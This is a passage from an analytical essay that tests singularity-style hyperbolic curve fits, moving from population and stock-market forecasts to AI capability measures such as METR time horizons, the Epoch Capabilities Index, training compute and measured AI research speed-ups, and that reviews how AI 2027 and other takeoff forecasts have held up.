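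A list of this kind can't show how well the method forecasts. It includes only bubbles that ended in crashes or severe corrections, so it leaves out any similar price rises that faded quietly, which would be false alarms. A curve fitted up to a known crash also doesn't show what date the same method would have given six months earlier. A proper test would record forecasts in advance and count all of them, including the false alarms.

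Such a test matters more because the formula is so flexible. The simpler version has seven adjustable constants, and a longer one has nine. Johansen and Sornette warn that the longer version has many almost equally good solutions and is practically impossible to fit to noisy data with only a few hundred points. When they applied it to 210 years of the Dow Jones index, they rejected most of the fits because the constants fell outside the ranges seen in earlier crashes. Five fits passed, and the best one gave 2053. They took its closeness to their population date as evidence of a common cause, but the power law without oscillations gave 2068 for the Dow.

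That fit also predicted that the index, which was about 11,000 at the start of 2000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it is still far below 100,000. The first prediction was only a few years early, but steady growth of about 6.5% a year would have reached the same range without a singularity. The second prediction depended on growth accelerating to about 15% a year to get from 40,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2026, and it failed badly. Johansen and Sornette had advised treating the extrapolation with great caution.

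Critical dates apply more naturally to breaking materials, because a beam or a slope fails at a definite moment. The landslide method mentioned earlier tracks the inverse of a slope's speed as it falls towards zero, much as the table above does with the inverse of population. For materials under stress, Johansen and Sornette report that the combined sound of all the small cracks predicts failure much better than a detailed study of individual cracks, because the final break comes from many cracks growing and joining.

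Failure forecasting has two advantages over the population forecast. Engineers can break many similar specimens to learn which signals come before failure, and a rupture can occur without any quantity becoming infinite. But a slope whose movement is accelerating can still slow down, as population growth did. The critical date is useful for slopes if acceleration usually ends in failure, which researchers have to establish from repeated cases, including slopes that stopped moving.

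### Can a missed date still be a useful warning?

Defenders of these forecasts say that critics take the date too literally. Rocha, who discussed the original paper with von Foerster, makes this case in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), a reply to a retrospective in *Science*. Rocha understood the paper's aim as showing that extrapolating past data with an unchanging model fails when a system can adapt and regulate itself, and urging people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did it for them. On this view, the paper was meant to encourage the population to regulate itself in time.

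Johansen and Sornette make the stronger claim that a singularity marks the approach of an abrupt change of regime. They argue that friction and the finite size of real systems smooth out the infinity, just as air drag and contact with the table stop a spinning coin that would otherwise wobble ever faster. They count the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the beginning of that change. The slowdown began about 80 years before their predicted singularity, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

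An error of 80 years is very large for someone planning ahead, and dividing it by the length of the record hides that. The slowdown had also begun thirty years before the paper was published, so the paper's date explained it only in hindsight. If both faster and slower growth count as a change of regime, almost nothing but continued steady acceleration would count against the claim.

The 1960 forecast is easier to defend, because it implied that population growth had to stop accelerating before about 2026, and the growth rate peaked only eight years after publication. A forecast of steady exponential growth would have set no such deadline, because at 2% a year the population would have reached only about 11 billion by 2026. The date was a correct and informative upper limit on how long the trend could last, but a poor estimate of when it would end, since the trend ended 58 years earlier.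 The forecast also did not indicate that the end would be a gentle slowdown.

Yakovenko argues that the hyperbola had to fail early because population can't keep adjusting faster once the time scale of growth, $1/g$, becomes comparable to a human lifetime. In a hyperbola with $k = 1$, $1/g$ equals the time left before the critical date. It was 48 years when growth peaked at 2.1% a year. Ord's argument about generation times is similar, but it concerns research rounds instead of human lives. Yakovenko's reasoning suggests that the slowest unavoidable step in the feedback helps determine how long before the critical date the curve breaks.

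## Which AI measurements could the model be fitted to, and are they accelerating?

AI capability has no standard unit, unlike the count of people used in every refit of the 1960 world population curve, so a forecaster has to choose a measure before fitting the model. The main candidates are the length of the tasks that AI can do, a combined index of test scores, training compute, and algorithmic efficiency. The first two have grown faster since 2024. But a single increase in the growth rate fits the public data at least as well as a growth rate that keeps rising, and a single increase doesn't lead to a singularity.

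### How the date depends on the scale

Raising $x$ to a power doesn't change the quadratic estimate, $g/g'$, but moving the zero point of $x$ does. The effect can be large for an index with an arbitrary zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores from many AI tests into this index and, by convention, sets the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, set new records between September 2024 and June 2026. A quadratic fit to their scores gives an index of 150.9 in September 2025, the middle of the data. At that point the index is rising by 14.4 points a year, and this pace is increasing by 2.6 points a year each year. The table shows the quadratic estimates from these three numbers.

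| Quantity used as $x$ | Years from September 2025 to the singularity |
|---|---|
| The index as published | 11.7 |
| The index plus 100 | 8.1 |
| The index minus 100 | no date |
| The exponential of the index | 5.5 |

If Epoch AI had set its two reference models' scores at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same test results would give no takeoff date.

The last row avoids this problem. If the index is the logarithm of capability, then $g/g'$ is the index's slope divided by its acceleration, which doesn't depend on the zero point or the size of a point. One reason to read the index this way is that, in the statistical model behind it, each extra point multiplies an AI model's odds of solving a given question by a fixed factor, so the exponential of the index behaves like those odds.

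Taking the logarithm of a quantity that already has a true zero does the opposite. Suppose AI can do tasks two hours long, and this length is growing hyperbolically towards a singularity five years away. The formula gives five years when applied to the length itself. When applied to the logarithm of the length, it gives 5.6 years if the length is in seconds, 6.3 years if in minutes, and no date if in hours.

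Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the choice of vertical axis. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but no AI measure has this property. The quadratic estimate still gives the same date if AI's true usefulness for research is some power of the measured quantity. Any other relationship would generally change the date, and nobody has established what the relationship is.

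### Measures with a ceiling

Test scores measured as percentages can't exceed 100%, so a hyperbola fitted to early scores would predict a singularity that can't happen. On MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had almost no room left to rise.

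Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five AI metrics in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. A summary of the same title lists them as MMLU scores, tokens per dollar, the time between frontier releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour. Only the number of papers curved towards a singularity, and it measures what researchers write about rather than what AI can do.

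The share of research work that AI does also has a ceiling. Some forecasters would convert this share into a speed-up. If AI does a share $s$ of the work in no time and humans do the rest at their old pace, research runs $1/(1-s)$ times as fast, a speed-up that becomes infinite when $s$ reaches 1. But the conversion itself creates this singularity. If $s$ rises linearly, $1/(1-s)$ is an exact hyperbola, even if $s$ rises only because people adopt existing tools.

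Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It has a floor instead of a ceiling, since it can't fall below zero, and it can't get very close to zero because no one can predict text perfectly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure for deciding when AI companies should slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several such measures.

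Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also misses everything models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces some of Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's version of the ECI, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

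Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this gap for open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). A singularity model fitted to loss would miss about half of that progress.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. Its staff record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. This measure has a true zero and no ceiling, which makes it one of the better candidates for $x$.

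In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the longest horizon belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729. The pace of growth depends on where the record starts:

| Start of record | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Acceleration would produce shorter doubling times in later windows. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

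Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, though. When METR replaced and added tasks, its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a month, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had also timed human experts on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

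By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. The doubling time therefore fell from 174 days in the first interval to 113 in the second, and the annual exponential growth rate rose by 0.78. If the errors in the three horizons are independent, the standard error of that rise is also 0.78. The true standard error is probably smaller, because all three models attempted the same tasks and some of their errors cancel. Fitting a curve to all the models would also reduce the error. Still, the estimates are uncertain enough that very different curves can fit them.

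Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's older data. Their curve matched the 15 record-setting models more closely than METR's exponential did, and its turning point was 6 June 2025. They presented this to show that such forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

There was already evidence against their curve when they published it. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. Horizons were about 100 minutes at the turning point, around June 2025, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which is missing from their data, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. The interval for that estimate extends down to about 110 minutes, so this model alone doesn't rule out their ceiling, but other measures kept rising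 in 2026, which makes a plateau at that level very unlikely.

Horizons have become harder to estimate since then. METR had already found in January that its tasks included few that the newest models couldn't do, and that problem was still growing in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results. This makes acceleration harder to detect, because the most recent points matter most and have the widest error bars.

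### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers far more models than the time horizon, but over a shorter period. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives that model a score of 166. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to models up to June predicts 165 to 166 for September, when OpenAI published its documents on GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also scored 166, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing first place.

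If the index is the logarithm of capability, a straight line means exponential growth. The quadratic fit used above curves upwards, with its slope increasing by 2.6 points a year each year, but the standard error of that increase is 2.5. At 95% confidence, these 13 scores are consistent with a singularity as early as 1.8 years after September 2025, and also with no singularity at all.

The evidence for some kind of acceleration is much stronger over a longer record. Epoch AI took the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and compared one straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The two lines did better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, with odds of 13.5 to 1 on one of the criteria. In random resamples of the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the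 new pace to the old was 1.3 to 3.1, and the breakpoint ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method applied to METR's time horizon gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

This test didn't compare the two lines with any smooth curve, so it can't separate a step from a gradual acceleration. Epoch AI made that comparison in April 2026 in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which fitted eight curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, used it to predict the next six months, and repeated this with later dates.

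On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, or because the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

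The hyperbola in this test is also more extreme than the one in the research feedback equation. It makes the *logarithm* of the time horizon grow like $1/(t_c - t)$. In ordinary hyperbolic growth, the horizon itself grows like $1/(t_c - t)$, and its logarithm grows far more slowly, like $-\ln(t_c - t)$. None of the eight curves has this ordinary form, so the test provides little evidence about whether it would predict well.

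Most of the tests behind the three accelerating measures involve mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other areas may have been slower. In November 2026, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, though the two had the highest ECI scores of any models.

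Revisions to the index can also alter small bends. Between two editions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 154.0 to 153.1. One point is about a month of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that gives better-founded error bars and lets users compare models directly, which should help with this problem.

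### A recent speed-up at one company

The strongest evidence for acceleration after 2024 comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

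Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, they gained about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as much.

The trend for the industry as a whole is a straight line, which makes Anthropic's speed-up less impressive. Anthropic's models scored below the record in late 2025 and set it in June 2026, so part of their speed-up could be catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

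Two growth rates, one before October 2025 and one after, also can't show whether the second is still rising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, which is some reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

### How a step imitates a singularity

Suppose the growth rate of capability doubles once, halfway through a record of length $W$, and is constant before and after. A quadratic fitted to the logarithm of the whole record turns the kink into a smooth bend. If the first growth rate is $s$, the fitted rate is $1.5s$ at the middle and rises by $1.875s/W$ per unit of time. The ratio of the two, $0.8W$, is the estimated time from the middle of the record to the singularity. For a four-year record, this puts the singularity 14 months after the data end, although growth is exponential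 from the kink onwards.

Epoch AI's breakpoint of April 2024 is close to this case, with a speed-up of 1.85 near the middle of a four-year record. Epoch AI's explanation is that, at about the same time, developers began training models to reason, relied far more on reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power for each answer. These changes could have happened without AI speeding up AI research. A forecaster can guard against the error by fitting the data after the breakpoint separately, as in the quadratic fit to the 13 reasoning models, but that shortens the record, making any true acceleration harder to detect.

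A surge of investment has the same effect while it lasts. If companies double their spending on chips every six months instead of every twelve months for two years, capability speeds up and then returns to its earlier pace. A model fitted to data that end during the surge would show acceleration and give a takeoff date.

A total can also accelerate when its parts grow at different but steady rates. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If each company had half the revenue and kept growing at its own steady rate, total growth would level off at tenfold a year, but the quadratic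 estimate would put a singularity about six and a half years away.

Revenue does feed back into progress by paying for more chips, but that loop would exist even if AI did no research at all.

### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a true zero and an obvious unit. It would be an excellent choice for $x$ if capability followed it closely. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute and METR's time horizons on the older tasks.

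| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 5.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 137 |

GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4 and has a time horizon 26 times as long. Grok 4 took almost eight times as much as GPT-5, and its horizon is slightly shorter.

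The largest training runs in the table show no acceleration. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but the estimates are too rough to tell whether growth slowed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic.

Figures from Anthropic make compute look even less useful as a stand-in for capability. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Anthropic used under $10^{26}$ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, released in 2025. Outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, so a curve fitted to public estimates would use inflated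 values, in addition to tracking compute rather than capability. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Algorithmic efficiency is the measurement closest to $A$ in the research feedback equation. It measures how much less compute a developer needs over time to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that it grows about sixfold a year. This is a doubling every 4.6 months, close to the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues assume. But the estimate is a single average over several years, so it can't show whether the growth is accelerating.

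Efficiency is hard to measure year by year from public data because the calculation has to divide out compute figures that companies keep secret. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's compute at between $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, that tenfold uncertainty equals 15 months of algorithmic progress.

Measured efficiency also depends on the scale of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the same technique saves 10% of compute in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. Growth in compute could then be mistaken for better algorithms, and the feedback from software alone would look stronger than it is. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies measure their progress every few months at the scale they are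 using, and asks them to publish the data.

METR saw Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them. These estimates are probably closer to the record that the 2014 method requires than any public series is.

### AI's contribution to AI research

A more direct approach is to measure the feedback itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, using its own models to rate the work. In November, OpenAI reported that the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to users to 79%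 for monitoring training runs.

Both figures are rising quickly, but neither measures how much AI speeds up research. A share of $s = 26\%$ would make research at most 1.35 times as fast under the formula $1/(1-s)$. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because AI may be taking over the tasks that matter least to progress.

Code output is easier to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output if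 the new code is as good and concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

Asking researchers hasn't settled the matter. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it gave little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim of fourfold productivity. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

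Anthropic said in a public document in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's own assessment is the only one of these that connects AI's help to the pace of progress. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but stresses that this is very uncertain and that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

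These guesses give an estimate of $q$, the ratio of AI-driven to human-driven progress in the 2014 model. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 units for every 1.2 from other sources, so $q$ is 0.67. With software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and a long delay in the carrying capacity, the exact formula gives a critical date 10 months away. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, which would put the date 13 or 9 months away, respectively.

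The narrow range is misleading because the 2014 model assumes that AI's contribution to the growth rate doubles whenever capability doubles. If the contribution grew only as capability to the power 0.39, the exponent implied by the figures of Chan and colleagues, the same $q$ would put the date 25 months away. If it didn't grow with capability at all, there would be no singularity. Measuring this exponent would require estimates of the speed-up from AI at several levels of capability under otherwise similar conditions, but METR's assessment covers only one company in one autumn.

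## What dates have accelerating curves given for AI, and how have they held up?

Accelerating curves have given dates from 2027 to 2034 for an AI singularity or takeoff. None of those dates has arrived, so the only test so far is whether progress has followed the path each curve predicted. Progress has been somewhat slower than AI 2027, the best-known of these forecasts, and faster than a rival curve that showed AI levelling off from 2025.

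### The shrinking doublings of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports the scenario by estimating when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

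The simpler of their two models extends METR's time horizon, using the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and its doubling time in March 2025 is 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 10% to slowing growth, and 45% to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

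That last curve has a singularity, because the doubling times form a geometric series:

$$4.5 + 4.5 \times 0.9 + 4.5 \times 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028. This is ordinary hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon = \log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.152. The date moves to April 2027 if the first doubling takes 2.5 months, and to September 2032 if it takes 9 months.

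The model forecasts when the horizon will reach the level a superhuman coder needs, which happens before the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland put that level at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The table shows how the assumed change in doubling time affects both dates, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. It leaves out the rest of the model, such as the speed-up from AI's help with research.

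| Each doubling, compared with the last | Horizon reaches ten years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | early 2039 | never |
| equally long | April 2031 | never |
| 5% shorter | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% shorter | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% shorter | July 2027 | September 2027 |

Critics objected, and the table confirms, that the 10% figure drove the result, even though the first version of the model used it as an exact value with little supporting evidence. They also objected that once a curve has a singularity, the other inputs hardly matter. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top delays the date by more than five years under exponential growth, but by only 13 months under the 10% curve. The starting point matters just as little. If AI in March 2025 had managed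 only one-second tasks, the 10% curve would reach a ten-year horizon about five months later, while the exponential would take almost four years longer.

Lifland replied in May 2025, as a personal opinion, that a forecaster who starts from a much shorter horizon should also consider acceleration less likely. Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons to expect any acceleration. First, METR's data showed the horizon doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019, though this rested on few data points. Second, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland conceded to critics that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. In December 2025 the document gained a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

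Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more specific argument for acceleration. An AI that can reliably notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working, so beyond some point longer tasks are no harder than short ones. Redwood Research thinks AI has already reached this point on some software tasks whose results are easy to check. If so, the time horizon on those tasks could become infinite without AI doing any AI research, much as the mean time between failures becomes infinite when a system stops failing. This singularity would result from how the time horizon is defined and would not imply a takeoff.

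The forecast depends more on the acceleration than on the singularity. A double-exponential curve with the same starting growth rate and acceleration as the 10% curve gives a horizon of 10 hours after 20 months, in November 2026, compared with 12 hours for the hyperbola. It reaches ten years in December 2028, when the hyperbola becomes infinite. Removing the singularity therefore delays reaching Lifland's threshold by eight months, compared with three years for removing the acceleration.

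### Revisions, and the record so far

In May 2025 Lifland revised the model in response to feedback, and the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. Making acceleration more likely at longer horizons, instead of deciding at the start of each simulation whether it would happen, added five months. Giving the 10% figure a range added one month.

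That last number seems to contradict the table because it is a median. Many of the simulations have no built-in acceleration, and in the rest a wider range makes some dates earlier and others later, so the median hardly moves. With all the changes together, though, the late end of the 80% range moved from 2039 to 2052.

Lifland and Jurkovic later also found a programming error. The code interpolated wrongly between today's small speed-up from AI and the large one expected from a superhuman coder. In their example, research halfway to that point should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. They estimated that the error shifted the median by about nine months, more than removing the singularity did in the comparison above.

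METR's measurements have kept up with the 10% curve so far. From February to November 2025, the longest 50% horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a factor of 5.3. Over nine months, the curve predicts a factor of 4.3, and an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time predicts 4.0. The interval for the latest horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, includes both predictions, so these data can't show whether doublings are getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The 2025 figure is 4.4 months, almost exactly the model's central value.

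Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

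Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it. Company leaders had expected progress slightly too early, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own projections of trends to the end of 2026 were also too low.

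### From time horizons to a measured speed-up

In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers, a somewhat different milestone from the superhuman coder.

By August, the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Another reason is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. The group prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over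 1 is 0.5, and the group assumes that this excess keeps doubling at a steady rate. That growth is exponential, so the new extrapolation has no critical date.

Their November forecast came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

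They now forecast when AI will become a superhuman researcher, which they define roughly as when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of it happening before 2029. The table shows the dates from several of their methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
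|---|---|
| Extend AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of AI's help exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

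The first method assumes no further acceleration. Its date is early because recent progress has been fast, so forecasting a takeoff in 2027 no longer depends on the curve that people criticised in 2025. The last method gives the earliest date, but that date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, since the methods share assumptions and some share data. METR's estimate was the biggest influence on the new forecast. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3. If AI's share of it stayed the same, the part due to AI would be about 1.2, which would remove much of the surprise and probably some of the urgency. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their earlier model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, so the new version might also be wrong.

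### Dates counted from full automation

Chan and colleagues give a length of time instead of a calendar date. Their estimates imply that, once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months and raise software quality 512-fold. The remaining doublings, infinite in number, would fit into the next month and three quarters, but Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen.

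The rounded forecast of 17 months depends heavily on definitions. Besides the critical dates of 16.65 and 19.00 months discussed earlier, Li and colleagues calculate a third, 11.54 months, which applies if "doubling time" means how long software would take to double at its present absolute speed, without compounding. The initial growth rate is then 22% a month instead of 15%. The three dates span more than seven months, although all use the same exponents and the same figure of 4.5 months.

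The forecast can't be tested yet, because AI doesn't do all the research at any company. It can be combined with the November forecasts. If full automation came in July 2027, the nine doublings would end in December 2028. The 10% curve in AI 2027 becomes infinite in the same month, but the agreement means little. That curve describes the length of tasks, while this forecast describes the efficiency of software and needs a starting date from a different model.

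### A hyperbola with a date in 2034

Pedersen gave each of five series its own hyperbola,

$$y(t) = \frac{k}{t_s - t} + c,$$

and looked for the critical date $t_s$ that made it fit best. For four of the series, the fit kept improving as the date moved further away. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line over the observed period, so the search was really choosing a line. Combining all five series gave no date either, only the last year that Pedersen had allowed the search to consider.

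The exception was the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour published in the previous twelve months, which gave a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series moved the date back to the edge of the search range, and removing any other had no effect on the date. After publication, a reader pointed out errors in three scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Correcting them did not change the date, even by a millisecond, because the scores had no influence on it.

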